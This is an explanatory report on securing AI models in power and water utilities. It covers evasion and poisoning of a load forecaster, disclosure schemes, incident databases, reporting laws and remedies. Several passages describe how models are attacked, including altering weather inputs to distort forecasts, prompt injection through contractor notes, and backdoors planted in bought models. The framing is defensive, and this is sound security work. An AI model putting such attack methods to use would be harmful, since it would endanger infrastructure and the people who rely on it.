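The largest recent collection of such opinion is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers over several rounds. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 AI experts, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk within their expertise, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought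 each level was over the next five years.

On average, the experts put the probability of catastrophic harm from people using AI for cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm at 21% without additional safeguards and 12% with practical, cost-effective ones. Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses. Weaknesses in AI systems themselves were a separate category and did not rank among the five most severe risks, although the experts gave each of the 24 categories at least a 5% chance of catastrophe.

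Saeri and colleagues say that these numbers measure belief, not frequency. The participants specialise in AI risk and have no established record as forecasters. People who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and earlier research found that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The study also reports sharp disagreement about the chance of catastrophe.

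Even if the experts' answers were exactly right, they would not determine which of the two flaws to deal with first. The study groups utilities with shops, warehouses and transport, its "substantial" level covers financial losses from $1 million to $100 million, and its questions cover harm anywhere in the world. Suppose the experts correctly predicted one attack of the kind flaw B allows over five years. If 100 utilities had similar forecasters, each would have about a 0.2% chance of such an attack per year, enough to put flaw B first by expected loss. If 10,000 utilities had them, the chance would be about 0.002%, and flaw A would come first.

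The written comments are more useful to an operator than the percentages. One participant expected frequent substantial incidents involving AI security weaknesses but thought catastrophe unlikely, though plausible through OT or critical services. Another argued that the vulnerability lies in the whole AI system and that whoever deploys the system must manage the vulnerability. Comments like these can reveal a path that the utility has missed. A small panel of the utility's own engineers, weather suppliers and security staff could comment on flaw B in the same way and estimate each row of the probability table separately.

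### Attacks that use AI and attacks on AI

Krawczyk and colleagues report that criminals already use AI to automate malware production and to send targeted phishing messages quickly and in large numbers. They also report that easily available AI tools may let people without technical skills carry out complex attacks. According to Thapa and colleagues, frontier AI can also speed up reconnaissance and help attackers coordinate multi-stage attacks. It is uncertain how much AI has increased the number of attacks, because many go unreported and definitions vary.

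All of this concerns attacks that use AI. An intruder can use a language model to break into a server that contains no AI, and can alter a forecaster's inputs without using AI. Intruders' use of AI is therefore a good reason to treat flaw A as more urgent, but only indirect evidence about flaw B.

If AI-assisted attacks tripled the chance of an attack on the analytics server to 15%, the expected loss from flaw A would rise to $30,000, and flaw B would come first only if its yearly probability were above 0.15%. But the same tools could help someone break into the weather company. If they tripled the chance of access to the feed and nothing else changed, flaw B's expected loss would triple too and the order would stay the same.

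AI could also affect which attack an intruder chooses. Distorting a forecast without being noticed takes some knowledge of power systems, which has probably discouraged most criminals. Thapa and colleagues expect frontier AI to lower such barriers. If a utility rates flaw B as unlikely to be exploited because few intruders would know how, it should revisit that estimate more often than the others in the table.

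## Reporting weaknesses and sharing what is learned

Suppose the utility decides to deal with flaw B, the evasion weakness in its load forecaster. Tests on a copy confirm that changing the weather feed by half a degree could cause a shortage on an evening with little reserve. Several organisations could help reduce the risk, but most don't know about the weakness.

### Whom to tell and what to include

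The utility should tell its own control room first, because staff can start comparing the feed with a second source the same day. It should then tell whoever can do something about the weakness.

| Recipient | What it can do | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Weather company | Secure the feed and look for past tampering | Which values matter and who can change them |
| Supplier of the forecasting product | Test the model, add safeguards and warn other customers | Product version, date of the last retraining, inputs changed, resulting error |
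| Maker of an underlying model, if there is one | Check other products built on the same model | Exact model version and how the product uses it |
| Other utilities with the same product or feed | Test their own forecasters and hold more reserve | The conditions in which the error causes harm |
| Government response team | Find other affected suppliers and coordinate dates | All of the above, in confidence |

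An outside researcher would normally report a weakness to the supplier first, and turn to a government team if the supplier did not answer. Finding the right contact can be difficult. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that many AI researchers said they were unaware of existing ways to report, and that even fewer knew of the coordinators that handle ordinary software flaws.

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security teams and incident databases. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Developers said that to fix a problem they need the model's name and version, the user's location, and whether the user reached the model through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most forms had a field only for the model's name or left the other details to a free-text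 box.

A report on the load forecaster should also include the access an attacker would need, the size of the change, the number of trials and the effect on generation. It should say whether anyone has published the weakness. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know this to decide what to handle first, but only two of the 12 forms include a question about it.

A report can contain too much detail. Speakers at the CVE Program's July forum complained of long AI-generated reports that hide the real finding, and one recommended including only enough detail to understand and reproduce the problem. The utility's reserve levels also don't belong in a report that goes to many recipients, because they would help an attacker choose which evening to strike.

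### When to publish if there is no fix

Flaw B may never get a patch, but delaying publication can still be useful if it gives customers time to put a compensating control in place. The supplier could warn its customers privately and give them two months to add a second weather source. It could then publish a notice that names the product, the possible consequence and the safeguard, but not the altered temperatures. If attackers are already using the weakness, the supplier has little reason to wait, because secrecy mostly keeps customers uninformed.

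In *Mind the Gap*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2025) consider it an open question how disclosure should work when nobody can fix the reported weakness. They propose "disclosure datasets", in which organisations would collect harmful inputs, such as prompts that made a model misbehave, and share them in batches instead of one at a time. Developers could use each batch to harden their next models, and everyone would share the cost of preparing the data. The delay before publication would also give suppliers time to restrict access to their models or add ordinary security measures.

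Sharing specific attacks suits language models better than load forecasters. According to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), an attack on one general-purpose system will often work on another, so a shared prompt is useful to many developers. For a load forecaster, the most damaging set of temperatures depends on the utility's model, climate and reserves, so other utilities would learn what kind of attack to test for but would have to do their own search.

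Batches also have disadvantages for language models. Attackers adapt, as Nasr and colleagues showed, so a model hardened against one batch may not resist later attacks. Publishing a batch also gives attackers ideas while some operators are still running the old model. It would be safer to send each batch to developers and operators first, and to exempt from the delay any input that attackers are already using.

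### Seven reasons existing schemes might fail

Bieringer and colleagues think the problem goes well beyond publication dates. They argue that adapting existing reporting schemes to attacks on AI is "doomed to fail", for seven reasons:

- **Secret models and data.** People can usually share and inspect the faulty part of a program. Companies keep models and training data confidential, so outsiders often cannot reproduce a reported weakness.
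- **Shared weaknesses.** Evasion can affect nearly any model that accepts inputs, so a report that one more model is vulnerable adds little.
- **Many incidents.** An attack may consist of a single altered input, which means that every query could be a separate incident.
- **Weak remedies.** For most large models, researchers find it hard even to judge whether a defence works.
- **Uncertain causes.** Bad behaviour may come from the training data, a reused model or the code, and it may be impossible to prove which.
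- **Varied uses.** A vision model that confuses red with green is dangerous in a self-driving car but much less so at a supermarket checkout that identifies apples.
- **A blurred border with ordinary security.** A thief can copy a model by querying it or by stealing the file. Practitioners tend to record only that the model leaked, although the two thefts need different remedies.

This position paper reasons from earlier research and does not test any reporting scheme. Some of its reasons are weaker than others. An attacker can exploit a buffer overflow with countless different inputs, but the CVE catalogue needs only one record for it because the catalogue lists flaws, not attempts to exploit them. Flaws without a fix aren't unique to AI either. Many plants run old controllers that will never receive a patch, and their owners can still use a CVE record to identify which devices to isolate.

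Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. Bieringer and colleagues suggest that the owner of an attacked model identify the underlying cause and reproduce it on a public model. For example, if a certain string makes a language model repeat its training data, other developers can try the string on their own models without seeing the original. If the owner can share the harmful input but not the model, it might train a substitute that behaves the same way, though the substitute could also reveal secrets. A zero-knowledge proof could also show that the secret model made the error without revealing the model, but that technology is still immature.

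Somebody has to check that the substitute behaves like the original. Bieringer and colleagues want an independent body to do this, hide the owner's identity and control access to the reports. They are wary of leaving the job to one government, and point to April 2025, when US government funding for MITRE to run the CVE catalogue nearly ran out. One of them works for the Responsible AI Collaborative, which maintains an incident database and could benefit from such a plan. The argument for independence is still good, because companies have reason not to send embarrassing reports to a competitor or a regulator.

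Their answer to the problem of shared weaknesses is that, if nearly every model has them, people should report which ones attackers actually exploit. This is the most useful proposal for an operator, because the utility could not estimate how likely an intruder was to choose flaw B over theft or ransom. It doesn't require a new scheme, because CISA already publishes a list of ordinary flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, and most entries use CVE identifiers.

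### Extending CVE and CWE

Dempsey and Grotto argue in *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems* for applying existing disclosure policies to AI, partly because many organisations adopting it are unaware of its vulnerabilities. This already works for some products built around language models. GCVE's *CWE-1427* lists CVE-2024-3303, a flaw in the software development platform GitLab that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private discussion. The record gives the affected version ranges, which end before 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2, so a scanner can find a vulnerable installation. Its owner can then update it without waiting for a general way to stop language models from following planted instructions.

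Earlier cases involving predictive models were handled less consistently. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) describes a weakness in Proofpoint's email filter that let outsiders build a copy of its model. The weakness received the identifier CVE-2019-20634, and the remedy was to limit the information the filter gave out. Researchers also found a way to get malicious files past Cylance's malware detector. CERT/CC published a notice about that weakness, but it received no CVE identifier.

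MITRE, which maintains the CWE list of weakness types, doubts that AI is as different from other software as AI researchers tend to assume. CWE describes insecure behaviour, whether it comes from design, code, configuration or data. Many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities also involve weaknesses common to most software. Apart from the adversarial-input weakness, the AI-specific types on the April 2026 list concern generative AI: failing to check its output, failing to keep user text separate from the developer's instructions, and choosing insecure settings.

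In October 2026, CWE 5.0 added a way to record the phase of an AI system's life in which a weakness arises and the phases in which people can detect or reduce it, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). This could help to distinguish weaknesses caused by poisoned training data from those introduced when an operator connects an unchecked feed, but analysts would still have to determine which of the two had occurred.

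The most practical attempt to extend the old system is at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which is home to both CERT/CC and an AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT). The university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains how the two teams handle AI reports that arrive through VINCE, CERT/CC's platform for coordinating disclosure. They review each report, look for other products with the same weakness and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can issue a CVE identifier or publish a vulnerability note, as CERT/CC did for Cylance.

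This partly answers the objection about shared weaknesses. A person who finds a problem in one model is unlikely to know who else is affected, but a coordinator can ask several suppliers at once. A note can also describe a widespread weakness without attributing it to one product.

"Doomed to fail" is therefore too strong for products built around language models, because there is often a supplier who can act on a report and release a new version. It is more accurate for manipulated predictive models, although a supplier could sometimes describe the weakness differently. For example, if the forecasting product accepts temperatures from a single source without checking them, a CVE record could list the missing check as the flaw, and a later version could add the check. This would not help a utility that built its own forecaster, because there would be no public product to list.

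### Flaws without an attacker

A predictive model can cause harm even if nobody attacks it. Suppose a water company uses a model to decide which pipes to inspect, and the model underestimates leaks in districts with poor maintenance records. Residents there lose water more often, but a security team could reasonably reject a report of the flaw because no attacker is involved.

Cattell and colleagues would include such cases in a process called coordinated flaw disclosure. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. Suppliers would state both in an extended model card, a standard description of what a model is for. An automated process would check whether others can reproduce a reported flaw, and an independent panel would settle disputes. The scope could expand to cover common uses the supplier had not planned for.

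The definition allows for the errors that every model makes. In Cattell and colleagues' example of a spam filter, the supplier learns almost nothing from a single missed message, but an easy, repeatable way around the filter is worth reporting. Likewise, a repeatable way of making the forecast 180 MW too low could be a flaw if the supplier promises smaller errors in the model card. Vague promises would be hard to enforce, so the buyer should negotiate the wording before signing the contract.

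Including harms beyond security makes sense when reports first arrive, because the person reporting may not know whether an attacker was involved. It is less suitable for deciding how to publish, because residents should hear about the biased pipe model quickly, whereas publishing details of flaw B early could help someone cause a blackout.

FLARE-AI, the reporting tool that Longpre and colleagues built after their survey, accepts a wide range of reports and sorts them early. Users first state whether harm has already happened, whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, and whether the report involves child sexual abuse material, which the tool does not accept. Only six fields are compulsory, and the others appear when they are relevant. The tool produces a machine-readable file, and users choose who receives it, including CERT/CC and AISIRT.

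The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations in designing the tool, which is open source but not yet a universal standard. On its release in July 2026, Zhu and colleagues described it as a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations. There is no evidence yet that it leads to more reports or faster repairs. It is designed for general-purpose AI, so it suits an office assistant better than a forecasting model trained for one utility. Longpre and colleagues leave for future work weaknesses that spread through retrained models or shared training data.

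### What the incident databases contain

A utility might search the public databases to find out whether anyone has attacked a model like its own. Bieringer and colleagues compared nine such collections as they stood on 25 June 2025.

| Collection | Entries | What it covers | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Over 4,500 | All four kinds* | Media, research papers |
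| AIRD | Over 2,000 | Attacks on AI | Submissions |
| huntr | Over 1,500 | Ordinary security | Submissions |
| AI Incident Database | Over 1,000 | All four kinds* | Media, research papers |
| Deepfake DB | 200 | Harmful uses of AI | Media |
| AI Vulnerability Database | 53 | All four kinds* | Media, research papers |
| LVE | 36 | All four kinds* | Media, research papers, submissions |
| Collection by Grosse and colleagues | 32 | Ethical problems, ordinary security, attacks on AI | Anonymous reports |
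| MITRE case studies | 31 | All four kinds* | Media, research papers |

*Ethical problems, ordinary security, attacks on AI, and the use of AI to attack or harm people.

The figures add up to at least 9,352 entries, but that total is meaningless. Collections that draw on the same news reports and papers probably include many of the same events, and the collections also count different things. Bieringer and colleagues describe AIRD as having few incidents, so most of its 2,000 entries must be something else, whereas all 32 reports that Grosse and colleagues gathered are incidents. The count also depends on the unit used within a single database. The 1,366 incidents in the AI Incident Database came from 5,499 reports, or about four reports per incident, according to figures cited by Krawczyk and colleagues.

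The collections show that people attack AI systems outside laboratories. Bieringer and colleagues mention malicious software components, malware detectors that attackers bypassed, and manipulated search results. Krawczyk and colleagues cite a study that found 89 real attack scenarios in two of the sources. Grosse and colleagues found that ordinary cyber incidents are still more common than attacks on AI.

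None of this gives the utility a case like flaw B. In one classification of the AI Incident Database, the sectors with the most harm include communications, transport, law enforcement and health, but not energy or water. This could mean that such attacks are rare, or that operators don't publicise them. Five of the nine collections rely on public information, and a utility that discovers a tampered weather feed has little reason to report it publicly.

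The format of the records is another problem. An OECD format that draft standards build on has 29 fields for describing harm, but none covers who attacked or which weakness they exploited. An entry about a blackout could therefore be complete without mentioning the altered temperatures. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) proposes a common format to make incidents easier to compare. A better format would help only if operators filled it in, and they are more likely to do so anonymously. Anonymous reporting is the best way to learn about attacks that companies would rather hide, but only the collection by Grosse and colleagues used it.

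### Plans for sharing in the United States

Companies in many sectors exchange warnings through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). The US government's AI Action Plan called for a similar centre for AI, the AI-ISAC. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan gave the task to the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the White House's cyber office. In February 2026 a senior CISA official, Nick Andersen, said discussions were continuing and that he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

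No government launch appears to have followed, but a private organisation opened under the same name in October 2025 (EIN Presswire, *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center*, 2025). Operators should therefore check which AI-ISAC they are dealing with. CISA (2025) has a voluntary playbook for sharing AI security information with the government and other companies.

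The government moved faster on ordinary software flaws that AI discovers. In July 2026 the White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that receives reports of such flaws and decides which are most urgent. The White House order behind it, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes a voluntary arrangement for finding software vulnerabilities and distributing patches. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* notes that Gold Eagle discloses flaws through VINCE and does not replace the usual channels for reporting vulnerabilities or incidents. Gold Eagle would suit flaw A, the coding error in the analytics server. Flaw B has no patch to distribute, so the utility should send it to CERT/CC.

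Legal risk also discourages sharing. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that exchange information about threats. As of November 2026, the law was due to expire in December, and a White House AI task force had discussed how operators could reveal vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. A new federal council for infrastructure companies omits the liability protection that its predecessor offered, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

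CISA has worked with infrastructure operators for years but has been absent from public discussion of the White House's AI task force. Experts told Geller (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026) that the group could have trouble working with operators as a result. They are probably right, because a utility is more likely to admit a weakness to officials it already knows.

### Whether the law would catch a manipulated model

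Three laws could require somebody to report a manipulated forecast. They apply to different people and have different triggers.

| Law | Who must report | What triggers a report | First deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of digital products | A vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or a severe incident affecting the product's security | 24 hours | 11 September 2026 |
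| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Providers of those systems | A serious incident, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days for infrastructure, usually 15 for other cases | Originally 2 August 2026; in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as December 2027 for infrastructure uses |
| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) | Operators covered by the rule | A substantial cyber incident or a ransom payment | 72 hours, or 24 for a ransom payment | When a final rule takes effect; CISA missed the October 2025 deadline and set a new target of May 2026 |

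The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability broadly enough to include a weakness in learned behaviour. If the supplier of the forecasting product had reliable evidence that an attacker had exploited flaw B, the supplier would probably have to report it. However, the supplier might argue that the fault was in the weather feed and that its product worked as designed. The Act would not cover a forecaster that the utility built for its own use, because nobody placed it on the market.

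The AI Act would be less likely to cover the case. Its high-risk category includes AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity or water, with water pressure monitoring given as an example. A model that helps to schedule power stations may not qualify. Even if it did, a blackout that ended the same evening would be hard to call an irreversible disruption, though it could still be reportable if someone died or suffered serious harm. Bieringer and colleagues point out that the Act defines reportable incidents by their harm, not their cause, so a report might omit the altered temperatures. Since August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models that pose systemic risk have had a separate duty to report serious incidents. This duty could cover the model behind an office assistant, but not a load forecaster.

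CIRCIA fits best because it applies to operators and covers attacks that disrupt services. Under the proposed rule, a utility that lost supply because someone falsified its weather feed would probably have to report the attack. The 72-hour reporting deadline starts only when the utility reasonably believes that a cyber incident has occurred, and staff could easily mistake the attack for an ordinary bad forecast.

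None of the three laws requires anyone to notify the authorities of a weakness that only a tester has found. They probably also wouldn't require a report of an attack that the utility's reserves absorbed, unless the supplier learned of it and had to report it under the Cyber Resilience Act. Reports of such near misses would help other utilities by showing what attackers try before anyone loses power. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines an incident to include events that could have caused harm. A reporting duty with that definition could cover the near miss, but only if somebody noticed that the temperatures were false.

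## Fixing a weakness or limiting the damage it can do

The utility has reported flaw B, the evasion weakness in its load forecaster, and its control room is watching the weather feed. The utility still has to decide whether to change the model, the systems around it, or both. For flaw A, the coding error in the analytics server, it only has to install the supplier's patch.

### Why retraining differs from patching

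A code patch usually changes one thing. For example, the supplier of a pump controller adds a check on the length of the input, and the rest of the program behaves as before. Even these patches can take a long time to arrive. Anthropic uses its Claude models to search open-source software for flaws. By 2 November 2026, it had disclosed 5,087 flaws and knew of patches for only 629, about 12% (Anthropic, 2026).

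Retraining a model can change all of its outputs. The simple forecaster from the section on grid models adds 15 MW for each extra degree in each of 24 hours, so an attacker who lowers every temperature by half a degree makes its forecast 180 MW too low. If the utility retrains it to add only 12 MW per degree, the same attack causes an error of 144 MW. But if a real heatwave makes every hour three degrees warmer, demand rises by 1,080 MW, while the retrained model predicts a rise of only 864 MW. The forecast is then 216 MW too low without any attacker, a larger error than the 180 MW the attack caused before retraining.

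The utility could recover some accuracy by making the model depend more on recent demand. However, this would move part of the weakness to the measurements database, because anyone who can write to it would gain more influence over the forecast. The utility would also have to repeat its earlier tests, because it ran them on the old model.

Complex models offer more ways to improve robustness with less loss of accuracy, but the two goals still conflict. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a survey of attacks and remedies, describes how to design models that both resist evasion and stay accurate as an open problem. NIST plans to update the survey every year, but the March 2025 edition appears to be the latest.

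### What makes repairs slower in OT

Replacing the model inside a power station's controller means taking the equipment out of service, so the operator may have to wait months for a planned shutdown. If the new model does not work properly, the next chance to correct it could be another year away.

Safety certification adds further delay. An assessor approves a particular configuration, and a retrained model may behave differently enough to need another assessment. An operator therefore has a reason to leave a certified model unchanged, even after a tester finds a weakness in it. CISA and its partners also warn that AI systems may not meet OT's strict safety standards at all, and that auditors can struggle to trace a model's decisions.

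Industrial equipment can also stay in service for decades, outlasting some of its suppliers. A controller's processor may be too slow to run a more robust model. Developers can shrink a model by storing its numbers less precisely (quantisation), but NIST reports that the smaller model inherits the original's weaknesses and gains new ones from the lost precision. If a supplier tests only the full-size model and installs the smaller one, its tests can miss those new weaknesses.

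These constraints favour compensating controls, which an operator can often install around a model without touching it.

### Training a model on attacks

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the current version of a model, adds the altered inputs to the training data with the correct answers, and repeats the process as the model changes. NIST lists it among the three main types of defence against evasion that have held up against strong attacks. It takes a lot of computation, because the developer has to create new attacks throughout training, and it usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

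Chung and Zhang's voltage-control experiment gives some evidence of how well this works on a grid. They trained one controller on the quick attack from the earlier test and another on the slower, more damaging one. Each controller learned from normal readings for the first 1,000 of 9,000 simulated days, so that it had a stable strategy before the attacks began. The researchers then altered the readings about half the time.

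The controller trained on the slower attack had no voltage violations under either attack, whereas an undefended controller had thousands. The controller trained on the quick attack had no violations under the quick attack but 257 under the slower one. Testing it only against the attack used in training would have missed this weakness.

Both defended controllers also scored slightly better than the undefended one on normal readings, at −6.73 and −6.88 against −7.11, where a score closer to zero is better. Defences usually make performance on normal readings worse. Chung and Zhang suggest that these controllers improved because the attacks made them practise in difficult conditions. The undefended controller also performed poorly, so there may just have been plenty of room for improvement.

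The defence involved frequent switching. The controller trained on the slower attack made 8.69 equipment changes per hourly step under the quick attack, compared with 6.24 under the slower one. Frequent switching causes wear on real equipment, so an attacker might still do some damage without pushing any voltage out of range.

The zero is a good result, but it covers only two closely related attacks, both held to the same 10% limit on changes used in training. The study did not test larger changes or a different type of attack. The result is strong enough evidence for a utility to try adversarial training on its own controller, but not to remove other safeguards.

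### Guarantees for small changes

A developer can sometimes prove that no change within a given limit will alter a model's output by more than a certain amount. The arithmetic behind the 180 MW figure is already such a proof for the simple forecaster.

For a neural network, a verification program can replace each input with a range, such as 29.5 to 30.5 degrees, and calculate the range that each layer of the network could then produce. The final range includes every forecast the attack could cause, but it may also include forecasts the attack couldn't cause. Suppose the program calculates a maximum error of 250 MW when the true maximum is 180 MW. This proves that a utility with 300 MW in reserve is safe, but it can't prove the same for a utility with 200 MW, even though that utility is also safe.

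NIST sees great potential in this method, but says that it requires a lot of computation, scales poorly to large networks and supports only some of the arithmetic that models use. Many load-forecasting models are far smaller than image or language models, so the method may suit them better than it suits most models.

Randomised smoothing is an alternative for classifiers, such as a model that decides whether a pipe is leaking. A program makes many copies of the pressure readings, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If the noise in each reading has standard deviation *σ*, and a share *p* of the noisy copies (more than half) gives the winning answer, no change smaller than

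*R* = *σ* Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter that answer. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. With noise of 0.2 bar and 97.7% agreement, *R* is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 bar.

The 0.4 bar limit applies to the combined size of the changes, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. If an attacker changes 16 sensor readings equally, the guarantee covers changes of only up to 0.1 bar each (0.4 ÷ √16). NIST adds that smoothing typically gives guarantees for only some inputs. Smoothing also needs many runs of the model for each answer, which may be too slow for a fast control loop.

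Both methods prove only that the model's answer is stable when its input changes by up to a set limit, not that the answer is correct. The guarantee does not cover larger changes, so it needs an input check that enforces the limit.

### Protecting the training data

Poisoning requires a different remedy, because the damage happens before anyone uses the model. The operator records where each batch of data came from and who handled it, and stores a cryptographic fingerprint that will no longer match if anyone edits the batch. Before retraining, the operator checks the fingerprints and looks for unusual records. It also keeps earlier versions of the data and the model, so that it can remove a poisoned batch discovered later and retrain.

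NIST describes several ways to find suspicious records. Developers can look for outliers, or train several models on different parts of the data and use the models' votes to decide which records to keep. They can also add records one at a time and exclude any that make the model less accurate. These methods assume that poisoned data look different from normal data or affect the model differently. Poisoning that makes a model worse at everything is usually easy to notice from its accuracy, but average accuracy may hardly change if the poisoning affects only a few chosen cases, such as demand on the hottest evenings.

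Provenance records, such as an AI bill of materials, help an operator find the affected models after a problem is found, but they can't show that the data are true. For example, a hacked meter can send false readings with a valid signature.

A bought model is harder to check. NIST notes that organisations may be unable to inspect a model's internal numbers for hidden behaviour the way they often can with open-source code. Researchers have described a way to plant behaviour that nobody could detect, although it is unclear whether the method would work in practice. An operator that cannot inspect the training data should rely more on limiting what the model can do.

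### Checking inputs before the model sees them

A simple program can catch some false readings without AI by checking them against physical laws. Suppose a water main carries 100 litres per second and splits into pipes that carry 60 and 40. If an attacker changes the reading for the main to 90, the flows no longer add up, and the program can reject the readings. But if the attacker also changes the reading of 60 to 50, the flows add up again and the program misses the change. The check therefore depends on how well the meters are protected, and it works best if at least one of them sends its readings over a separate network.

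Research on computer security shows the value and limits of such checks. In work that NIST describes, researchers attacked models that detect malicious websites or network traffic, where the inputs also have to obey rules. Attacks borrowed from image recognition often produced impossible inputs, which a check could reject. The researchers then designed attacks that followed the rules.

The utility can't use a conservation law to detect a false temperature forecast, so it needs a second weather company's forecast for comparison. The two forecasts often differ by half a degree in a given hour without any attack, but many of these differences cancel over a day, whereas the attack lowers the forecast for every hour. Suppose that, in past records, the average difference over 24 hours exceeds 0.3 degrees on only about one day in 100. If the utility rejects the feed on such days, an attacker has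 to keep the average change to about 0.3 degrees, which limits the error to 24 × 15 × 0.3 = 108 MW instead of 180 MW.

A separate program that compares the two feeds is easier to understand and test than a model that receives both and learns which to trust. NIST reports that this kind of learning often fails in models that combine different types of data, such as images and text. Altering one type can still fool them even though the other contains the correct information.

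### Limiting what a wrong output can do

An operator that cannot prevent a model from being wrong can still limit the consequences. This is particularly important for language-model agents. Current defences against prompt injection are incomplete, so NIST suggests that system designers assume an attack is possible whenever a model reads untrusted material.

One approach is to divide the work between models with different permissions. In the water utility's case, one model reads the contractors' notes but has no tools and can only fill in a form with a valve number, a date and a status. An ordinary program checks the form, and a second model, which never sees the notes, uses the result to update the maintenance schedule. A hidden instruction to change pressure settings therefore cannot reach a tool. The form can still contain false information, such as a record of a relief valve inspection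 that never happened, so the utility should require other evidence before closing a safety inspection.

A predictive model rarely needs permission to change anything except its own output. CISA and its partners give the example of a maintenance model with read-only access to plant data. They also recommend that data move only one way, from the plant to the AI system, so that an intruder who takes over the AI system cannot use the same connection to get into the plant's network. A device called a data diode enforces this physically.

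One-way transfer protects the plant's network but not the decisions its staff make. If control-room staff read a false forecast from the office system and schedule too little generation, the attack has succeeded without any data passing back through the diode. One-way transfer is also unsuitable for a model that has to control equipment, and it doesn't stop flaw B, because the false temperatures come in from outside.

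Human approval can stop a bad decision if the person has enough time and independent information. CISA and its partners warn that when AI directly affects control, a problem can grow before staff notice it. They suggest adding points where a person must intervene, and training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as voltage readings, vibration or what they can see and hear. A supervisor who sees only the forecast and an "approve" button has no basis for rejecting the forecast. Showing last week's demand and the second temperature feed on the same screen would help.

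Human approval also becomes a weaker safeguard with use, because people may stop checking a model that has been right for months and lose the skills to work without it. An operator can measure this by occasionally inserting a known error into a training exercise and counting how many people catch it.

The last resort is to stop using the model. CISA and its partners advise operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, and to include in their safety and incident procedures ways to bypass or replace the AI. In place of the load forecaster, an operator could use demand on the same weekday last week, adjusted by an experienced member of staff, and hold extra reserve to cover the larger errors. The next section covers the alarms that could trigger such a switch.

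A fallback fails if it depends on the same corrupted input. A conventional statistical forecast that uses the compromised weather feed, for example, would be no safer than the learned one. Attackers could also exploit the fallback itself by tripping the threshold that activates it, forcing the utility to buy extra reserve day after day, though this is much less harmful than a blackout.

### Why two safeguards may be little better than one

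Operators normally combine several remedies, because each can fail. Suppose the utility has two safeguards against a false forecast, and each misses 1% of attacks. If their failures are independent, both miss

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%.

Now suppose both safeguards rely on the same temperature sensor, which has a 0.5% chance of being compromised, and that neither works when it is. If each safeguard still fails 1% of the time overall, about half of its failures come from the sensor. The other half come from its own faults, which occur about 0.5% of the time. The chance that both fail is then

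0.005 + 0.995 × 0.005025² ≈ 0.005025, or about 0.5%.

This is 50 times the figure for independent safeguards, and almost all of it comes from failures of the shared sensor. Adding a third safeguard that used the same sensor could not reduce the failure rate below 0.5%. If one of the two safeguards had its own sensor, still failed 1% of the time, and had no other connection to the other safeguard, the figure would return to 0.01%.

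It can be difficult to see that safeguards depend on the same source. The utility's automatic check might compare data from two weather companies that both buy it from the same supplier, and the employee who approves the schedule might read the temperature on one of those companies' websites. The inventory should show where each safeguard gets its information.

Even with separate sensors, the two safeguards are not independent against an attacker. Unlike a random fault, an attacker can wait for a night when one safeguard is down for maintenance, or design an attack that defeats both. The 0.01% figure is therefore a best case, and testers should attack the safeguards together instead of testing each one separately and multiplying the results.

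### How to verify a repair

Operators have good reason to distrust an untested repair. NIST cites studies in which researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting altered inputs and 13 other defences. Some defences only hid the gradient that attackers use to search for harmful changes. These models appeared safe because the search failed, but attackers could still fool them by estimating the gradient another way.

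Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Never compromise with vulnerabilities*, recommend adaptive testing before deployment, with both white-box and black-box attackers. For the utility's repair, the comparison of two weather feeds, the tests might look like this:

| Test | What the utility does | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the old attack | Lowers all 24 temperatures in one feed by half a degree | The check rejects the feed |
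| Try an adaptive attack | Lowers them by just under 0.3 degrees, on a day when the feeds otherwise agree | The attack passes, and the forecast is up to 108 MW too low |
| Recheck normal performance | Runs three years of past weather through the check | It rejects the feed on about 11 days without an attack |
| Exercise the fallback | Schedules a day's generation without the model, first as a drill | Staff learn how long it takes and how much extra reserve they need |

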